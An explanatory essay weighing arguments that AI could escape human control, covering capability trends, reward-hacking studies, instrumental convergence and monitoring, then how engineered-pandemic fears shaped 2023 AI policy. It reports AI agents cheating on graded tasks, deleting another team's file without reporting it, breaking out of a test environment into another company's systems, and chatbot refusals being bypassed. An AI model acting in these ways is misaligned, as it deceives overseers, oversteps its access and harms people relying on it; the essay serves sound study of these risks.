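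The argument that AI could escape human control has five premises, and loss of control follows only if all of them hold. The first is that AI exceeds human ability, which alone would make it a very good tool. The second is that its goals are wrong, a defect that people could ordinarily repair. The third is that the system avoids correction, as it might when correction would stop it achieving its goal, which would make repair difficult. The fourth is that it has money, computer access or people willing to do things for it, without which it could do little outside the laboratory. The fifth is that nobody steps in soon enough to limit the result to an expensive incident.

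In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a similar argument from the philosophical literature. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Their version includes Good's intelligence explosion. The five premises don't require such rapid progress, but an explosion would leave people much less time to correct a mistake.

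### How small disagreements multiply

Someone can think each of the five premises is more likely than not and still think loss of control is unlikely, because all five have to be true. The chance of that is found by multiplying the probability of each premise, assuming the ones before it are true. The figures in this table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Premise, assuming those above it | More worried reader | Less worried reader |
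|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability in the relevant skills | 90% | 70% |
| Training leaves it with unintended goals | 80% | 60% |
| Those goals favour keeping resources and avoiding shutdown | 80% | 60% |
| It has the means to act | 90% | 70% |
| People do not correct it in time | 70% | 50% |
| **All five** | **36%** | **9%** |

The two readers differ by 20 percentage points on each premise, and neither calls any premise improbable. Yet one reader's total is four times the other's. If they compared only their totals, they might think they disagreed about something fundamental.

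Calculations like this are easy to misuse. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used the case to warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split a story into many steps, hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and forget that a candidate who has passed five stages is probably strong enough to pass the sixth. The steps here are linked in a similar way, since a machine that plans better than its makers is also more likely to find the means to act. The table also covers only one route and omits the gradual loss of influence that the Singapore Consensus describes. These mistakes make an estimate too low, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that naming a mechanism can also make an outcome seem more probable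 than it is.

### Whether AI will exceed human ability

The best-known measurement of growing AI ability is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

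The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's pace of doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

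The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive but does little to discount recent progress, because current models can do tasks far longer than 30 minutes, and beyond that length, longer tasks do get steadily harder.

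Even people who know the data well struggle to forecast time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original guess but comes from harder tasks.

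The best objection to this premise is that such tests measure the wrong skills. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers, and cautioned that it may be less general than it looks. Taking control from people who are trying to keep it would presumably require a good deal of judgement, and METR has also tried tasks that need it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

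The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised by those results. In April 2025 he and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay arguing that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. Chess programs easily beat people because a chess position contains all the information the program needs. In much of life, they argue, performance is limited by how much anyone can know, and people with ordinary tools are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they could be proved wrong, although measuring time horizons on software tasks cannot test them.

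Internal data from AI companies help quantify the objection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on the outcomes of their own staff's tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's.

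If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, models would close even a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half. Naam's stronger objection is that they are not doubling that fast. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The disagreement is therefore more about when AI will exceed human ability than about whether it will, and extra years matter a great deal if people use them to prepare.

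AI might also speed up its own development, which is the first stage of Good's explosion. METR looked for this, with unusual access to the company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects catastrophe if this continues, also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Doubled speed is also far from a runaway process, which would need each gain to produce another at least as large.

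### Whether training produces the intended goals

Wiener's warning and the King Midas story both depend on a machine taking its instructions literally. Modern chatbots mostly don't, because training on an enormous amount of human writing has made them good at working out what people mean. They can also explain moral rules better than many people can. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on commercial grounds that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

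Defenders of the argument reply that a model can understand a rule without acting on it. Developers commonly train a model by having a grader, often another program, score its work, and adjusting the model to make high scores more likely. The model could learn to do what users want or to do whatever scores well. Either way, it will produce good work as long as the grader detects every mistake.

Graders miss some mistakes, which allows for reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the first results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*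 (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

These results suggest that developers can make cheating rare, which counts against the pessimists. Differences between the best models mean little, since the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. More importantly, a tendency to cut corners is not a long-term goal. A low score also doesn't prove that a model has good goals, because it might behave well only where it detects a test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. It has a written policy to address this conflict of interest.

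*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that seldom cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the shared record showed a cheat that had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. A company that tests a model by itself could therefore get a reassuringly low cheating rate that does not apply to a team of agents. But the agents were copying an example, as people also do, and the experiments do not show that the agents shared a plan.

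It is harder to tell why a model behaves well. If a coding assistant switches to a style that it believes its grader prefers, it may be trying to get a higher score, or it may have inferred that the programmer prefers that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers trained models further on invented documents, so that each model came to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and then observed which preference it followed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

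The experiment is fairly direct evidence that this kind of training can produce an aim nobody intended. But the evidence comes from one run of a model that is now old, without the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive, and pleasing a grader is not the same as seeking power. Still, the result undermines the assumption that more training on well-graded tasks always brings a model closer to what its users want.

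### Whether most goals favour avoiding shutdown

Hinton's robot, with its sub-goal of getting more power, is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whether a machine's final aim is curing cancer or counting blades of grass, it will achieve little after somebody switches it off, and it will usually achieve more with extra money and computing power. A machine that can plan therefore has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, even if it has no survival instinct.

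LeCun, who did not sign the extinction statement, has long objected that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in a social species and that intelligence alone does not produce it. This misses the argument, which relies on planning, not instinct. A better objection comes from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Such an agent would lean towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more options open later. Gallow did not find that it would generally lean towards acquiring resources or preserving itself, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

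This premise also depends largely on how far ahead a system's goal reaches. A program whose only aim is to translate a letter by noon would gain nothing from controlling a power station, and after noon it would have no reason to resist being shut down. If developers built only systems like that, the premise would mostly fail. But they are competing to build agents that work for days on open-ended projects, where extra access or time would be useful much more often.

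There is little evidence on this premise, and none of the 2026 measurements tested it directly. The nearest thing to a natural example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test left their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents obtained unauthorized access because it helped with a task, as the theory predicts, but they were seeking a test score rather than lasting control.

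### Whether AI will have the means to act

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that people adopt new technology slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals, because regulators and managers want proof of reliability before they hand over control. So there should be years in which AI is very capable but has little control over anything dangerous.

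According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments built AI into nuclear decision-making or if a model gained unauthorised access.

The reply is that loss of control could begin somewhere less well guarded. Software agents need access to computers to be useful, and users give them that access along with passwords and payment details. The company that makes a new model is also usually the quickest to adopt it. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, then AI has a considerable role in the one industry where a misdirected system could influence its own successors, and slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent that.

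Swoboda and colleagues also point out that a superintelligent system could get resources without anyone formally granting them, for instance by trading on financial markets or persuading people to help. This reply takes superhuman persuasion for granted, though Narayanan and Kapoor expressly deny that it is coming. For systems short of superintelligence, the access that people choose to grant matters most.

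### Whether people will correct it in time

Several popular objections to the argument concern this premise. Swoboda and colleagues turned them into formal arguments to test them. According to one, which they call the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with familiar human failings, such as recklessness, greed or believing the hype. On this view, there are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, and doing so would also reduce the existential risk, leaving little need to study scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

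The argument is partly sensible. Competent regulation and honest testing would help against nearly every danger from AI, and the engineers who disabled the brake in Uber's car show how an ordinary failing can cause harm. But Swoboda and colleagues find a dilemma in it. Some dangers don't seem to come from human frailty, such as when separate research groups each behave responsibly but produce results that are dangerous together. If a defender replies that failing to foresee this is also a frailty, then every technological accident counts as one and the claim means very little. If the defender names the particular failings that matter, somebody has to study the takeover scenarios to identify them.

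They also doubt that people can overcome their limits well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong. This doubt seems right, and they could take it further. If people are as careless as the frailty argument supposes, there is reason to expect them to correct a dangerous system too late.

The checkpoints argument holds that people would have to make several choices before a machine could destroy them, and could stop at any one. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. Blake Richards and colleagues, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would for a long time depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and so would want to preserve them,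 much as people want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the later checkpoints offer little protection, because the arguments for them assume that a superintelligence would be no better than people at planning or persuasion. A superintelligence that depended on human electricians would have a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps unaware that anything was wrong, but this would not give anyone control over what it did. The earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, offers much better protection. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Yudkowsky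 would agree, but he and Pinker differ over whether restraint comes naturally to companies in a race. No leading company announced a pause in response to the 2023 pause letter, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a form of control that does not require anyone to outwit a superintelligence. They argue that there are other options besides trusting a model's goals or having a person watch its every action. Engineers already keep powerful and imperfect systems in check with audits, automatic monitoring, cut-outs, and rules that give each program only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working lives supervising AI as it takes over more tasks. This approach does not require a model with perfect goals, but it does depend on the monitors working.

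Monitors matter most when a model does not report its own failures. A supervisor can respond to an open refusal by arguing with the model or reassigning the job, but if the model does the job badly without reporting it, nobody can correct the problem until a monitor catches it.

The agent that deleted another team's file is a small example, and much less serious than an agent resisting shutdown. Gray Swan's researchers noticed the deletion, but they had written the scenario and knew what to look for. Companies that monitor agents doing ordinary work seldom have that advantage.

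Outsiders have even less information, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's published assessment. This matters because checkpoints work only if the people deciding whether to stop know what they are deciding about. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is sensible from a safety point of view, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's word.

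### From loss of control to the death of everyone

The five premises end with people losing control. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.

The strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case starts from how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals into it, and they cannot read the resulting aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and in the process gave them a liking for sweet food and sex. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Their preferences had matched the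 selection pressure only while their options were limited. On this view, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a far more powerful system would do with options it never had in training.

The second part is that engineers would have only one attempt. They normally learn from failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would stop them from trying again. Every safety method must therefore work the first time on a system more powerful than any they tested it on. The book compares this to space probes, which engineers can examine at length on the ground but sometimes lose because nobody can repair them after launch. If the safety methods failed, people would die because the machine had other uses for the land, energy and materials they depend on, not because it hated them.

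This also explains why the authors would find the table of probabilities misleading. They think most of the later steps are nearly certain because nobody knows how to give a powerful mind chosen aims, so they do not treat the five steps as separate. They compare their forecast to predicting that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, which anyone can do without knowing the moves.

The argument's weak point is the sharp line it draws between before and after an AI could win. Evolution involved no deliberate testing, whereas developers can examine a model, retrain it and try again many thousands of times, on systems only slightly weaker than the next. If ability grows in small steps, most failures should appear while people can still recover from them, as the cheating did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no safe test can include the decisive difference, which is whether the system could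 win. Much of the disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which nobody has yet measured. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because chess players accept the same rules and start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the pieces against an AI.

In September 2026, Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, disputed the argument's last step. He objected that a hostile superintelligence does not by itself imply everyone's death. The objection is a good one, because the world's eight billion people are spread across every continent and thousands of remote islands. A disaster that killed nine in ten would be far worse than anything in recorded history but would still leave 800 million alive. Killing the survivors would not obviously help a machine gain control.

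People who fear extinction have had trouble filling in this step. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the same reporters that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the laboratories recruit. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an amateur cannot describe how the chess program will win either. That is fair up to a point, but people would have to accept the conclusion without being able to check the steps, and a forecast of that kind needs very strong premises.

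Marcus's objection lowers the probability of extinction more than that of existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If the more worried reader in the table accepts the 36% chance of losing control but gives only a 25% chance that everyone then dies, the probability of extinction falls to 9%. In the other 27%, at least some people survive, and the loss of control may be temporary or permanent.

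## How engineered pandemics entered AI policy in 2023

Unlike the extinction forecast, the pandemic scenario describes how the deaths would happen. A person who wants to kill a great many people learns how from a chatbot, which doesn't need goals of its own. In 2023 the idea moved from a classroom in June to a Senate hearing in July. By early November it had influenced an American executive order and a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union.

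### Expertise as the barrier

Biological attacks are very rare, and one possible reason is that hardly anyone who wants to start a pandemic is able to. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able. Among 30,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there would most likely be none. If AI made 30 million people capable, the expected number would be 30. This calculation assumes that skill and murderous intent are unrelated, but it shows why the argument is mostly about whether AI could help beginners.

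*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early paper on the subject, gives reasons why a chatbot might teach better than a search engine. A chatbot can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and point out things the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about the material the cult was using, a mistake a tutor might have corrected. The paper leaves open whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such things better than search engines did.

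Knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen. The table adapts this chain in general terms and adds the outbreak.

| Stage | How far information helps | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Little, though a plan that looks easy may tempt more people to try | A wish to cause mass death |
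| Planning | A great deal | Judgement about which information is correct |
| Obtaining materials | Somewhat | Money, access and suppliers who don't refuse |
| Making a live pathogen | Somewhat, with instructions and troubleshooting | Hands-on skill, equipment and a laboratory |
| Growing and testing it | Somewhat | Hands-on skill, facilities and time for failed attempts |
| Release | Somewhat | Safe handling and avoiding discovery |
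| Outbreak | Hardly at all | The pathogen, people's immunity and the public-health response |

The laboratory stages depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. A beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but has to make several loaves to learn how that feels. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a chatbot that can explain everything in the textbooks lowers it very little.

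*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the skill to handle pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of them. Pathogens are living things that change and react to how people handle them, so a weapon-maker faces a long period of trial and error. The usual reply is that newcomers to a laboratory mostly ask their seniors how to check whether the last step worked, or why it failed, rather than how to hold a pipette, and a chatbot can answer such questions. Both sides have a point, and only experiments with beginners in real laboratories could show how much of the skill is tacit.

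### An hour in a classroom

A one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the argument famous. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, while those with graduate training in the sciences sat out. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, Bing, Bard and other chatbots, and asked the chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic.

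Together, the chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens, pointed the groups to published laboratory procedures and gave advice on obtaining materials and help. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got around the refusals with tricks already circulating online. The third group received no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic-capable agents, chatbots would make those agents "widely accessible", even to people with almost no laboratory training. They also conceded that chatbots "cannot yet" guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four suggestions was especially likely to cause one. For one of the four, the chatbots left out an essential requirement, and a beginner would probably not have noticed the omission.

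More importantly, no group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Participants could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, which makes it hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. The exercise involved no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations, calling their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. It was a reasonable way to find out that the chatbots' safeguards were weak, but it could not show that the chatbots had made anyone more dangerous.

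The paper's recommendations went further than its evidence supported. It called for outside specialists to test any new model larger than GPT-3 before public release. It also called for developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which it estimated at under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. It recommended that every company that makes synthetic DNA screen its orders. The case for screening hardly depends on the exercise, because an order for dangerous DNA is a risk whether or not AI helped the customer write it.

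Kevin Esvelt, the senior author, was good at getting attention, and a news story in *Science*, summarised by MIT News, reported his warning that AI could help someone with "no science background and evil intentions" design and order a pandemic virus. Other headlines were even less cautious. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* credits the finding to a study, although nobody in the study created a virus. It also attributes the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) was more careful, noting that designing a virus on a screen is not the same as making it in a laboratory and successfully releasing it.

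Esvelt also helped prepare a demonstration for the White House that year. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, then put the unassembled ingredients in test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a meeting. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, and describes the box as slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube. The demonstration was weak evidence of what beginners could do, because a professional genetic engineer had questioned the chatbot and chosen the ingredients.

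### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided AI's risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones two to three years away, and long-term ones that included a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to focus on the medium-term risks, above all the biological ones, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts.

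He wrote that some steps towards a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. Current models could supply part of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", he wrote, a "straightforward extrapolation" from current systems to those Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces".

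Amodei predicted a substantial risk that models in 2025 or 2026 would be able to help with an attack if they had no safeguards. He did not predict an attack, or that the models on sale would help with one. Because developers did add safeguards, the absence of an attack would not show whether his forecast was right. Researchers could still test whether models had the ability, and controlled studies of it began to appear in 2024.

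Some coverage was less careful and left out Amodei's condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that this could happen in "as little as two years". TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added human extinction to its headline and misidentified Amodei as a senator, but it did report his view that AI could not yet help build such a weapon. The omission is partly understandable, because in the spoken version, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei went from the missing pieces to many more people carrying out large-scale attacks, with no mention of guardrails in between.

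Anthropic's evidence stayed private, though Amodei offered the senators a confidential briefing. The best public description came that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). Gryphon, his consultancy, had tested Anthropic's models with several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, asking each one at least ten times because the answers varied. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and they answered a few critical ones accurately nearly always. One of his colleagues, who had done postdoctoral research on a pandemic-capable virus, found the models' advice on common laboratory problems as good as a postdoctoral researcher's.

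Casagrande's team also put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions of the models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier. The simulated earlier versions did significantly worse, which supports Amodei's extrapolation because it shows improvement over time. But good answers don't show how much they would help a beginner, and Casagrande admitted that nobody had yet made a large enough comparison with other sources of information.

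Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March, before the MIT exercise. Anthropic's own study was well under way by June. The exercise made the risk easy to report, but people with access to officials were already warning about it.

### From testimony to official texts

Engineered pandemics first entered AI policy through companies' own rules. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of precautions that become stricter as models become more capable. The policy covers large-scale devastation caused by misuse, such as the creation of bioweapons, or by models acting on their own against their designers' intentions. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The comparison makes AI testing look slightly better than it is, because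 a laboratory usually knows which pathogens it holds, whereas a developer has to discover what its model can do.

OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes how a team would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including help with weapons of mass destruction and the ability to operate without human supervision. According to OpenAI (2025), developers could continue work on a model only if it scored "high" or lower after safeguards. The chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, and the board could overrule the chief executive. The companies could rewrite these promises, and by July 2026 Anthropic had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

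President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, included both scenarios (Federal Register, 2023). A model could qualify by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition dealt with the same underlying ability as Amodei's forecast.

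Developers of such models had to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the government. Until officials wrote guidance on testing, the results had to cover any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire biological weapons, or whether it could copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these rules applied to models based on the computing power used to train them. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

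Models of genes and proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single computing-power threshold set for chatbots would have missed nearly all of them. Regulators like computing power because it is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small biological model might be more useful to a terrorist than a large one.

Another part of the order dealt with biology directly. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The government was still assessing how large the risk was when it began to regulate it, which is defensible when waiting for an answer could be harmful.

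The executive order's most practical measure concerned synthetic DNA. Until then, companies that make it had screened customers' orders voluntarily. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that government advisers had been recommending mandatory screening for decades. The executive order made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding, and the detailed framework came out in April 2024, according to NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI*. Customers who took no federal money could still buy from companies that didn't screen. Even so, a measure that biosecurity experts had failed to get for years advanced because it was now part of AI policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that a later executive order renewed the funding condition.

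On 26 October, British prime minister Rishi Sunak began his list of AI's dangers with chemical and biological weapons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He put losing control of AI last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

A week later he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) expresses special concern about risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" and mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not contain the words "pandemic", "weapon" or "extinction". The vague wording helped the United States and China agree to the same text, which bound neither to do anything specific. The UK government's narrower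 statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not China.

### Why the scenario suited policymakers

Officials who thought rogue AI was science fiction could still believe that a terrorist might use a chatbot to help engineer a pandemic. In that scenario a person intends the harm, so officials didn't have to decide whether a machine can have goals. Governments have also long tried to prevent people from using technology to kill.

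The executive order also assigned work on biological risks to existing departments with relevant staff, namely Homeland Security, Defense, Energy and Commerce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by the end of Biden's term as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, coordinating the agencies that deal with such hazards. No comparable bureaucracy existed for keeping control of a superintelligence. Staffing cuts early in Trump's second term showed that a government can lose such a bureaucracy quickly.

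Covid-19 had made the harm easy to picture, and senators in 2023 already knew what a pandemic does to schools, hospitals and an economy. Science|Business said the MIT exercise would frighten everyone who had lived through the pandemic. Soice and colleagues also drew the connection to Covid-19, citing a figure of at least 20 million deaths.

National security gave the subject urgency and support from both parties. Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess national security risks, which was a reason to test models before settling the rest of AI regulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes Amodei as saying that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". In his written testimony, he said long-term risks were too abstract to make policy about, so it might be best to approach them through nearer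 ones that would "serve as practice".

These advantages don't make the scenario more probable. A threat that fits into existing departments' work will get attention sooner than an equally serious one that doesn't, and politicians can easily mistake that fit for evidence that the threat is more likely.

Some biosecurity experts thought the policy did not go far enough. Nine days after Biden signed the order, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University asked a Senate subcommittee for a rapid assessment of whether it dealt adequately with the most severe biological risks or whether Congress needed to act.

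### The critics and their answers

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article opens by citing a Vox warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" and a New York Times opinion piece suggesting that AI might save people or construct viruses to kill them. It accepts that chatbots may help someone looking for information, but considers a rise in the use of biological weapons unlikely over the next few years, because states and terrorists have seldom succeeded with such weapons and new science has rarely ended up in them. The US State Department sponsored the article, which warns against hype about a scenario the US government had put into an executive order.

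History is good evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence about whether AI could make them easier to build. The argument in 2023 was that AI might remove one of the past obstacles, a lack of knowledge. History would refute that argument only if a lack of knowledge had never been much of an obstacle.

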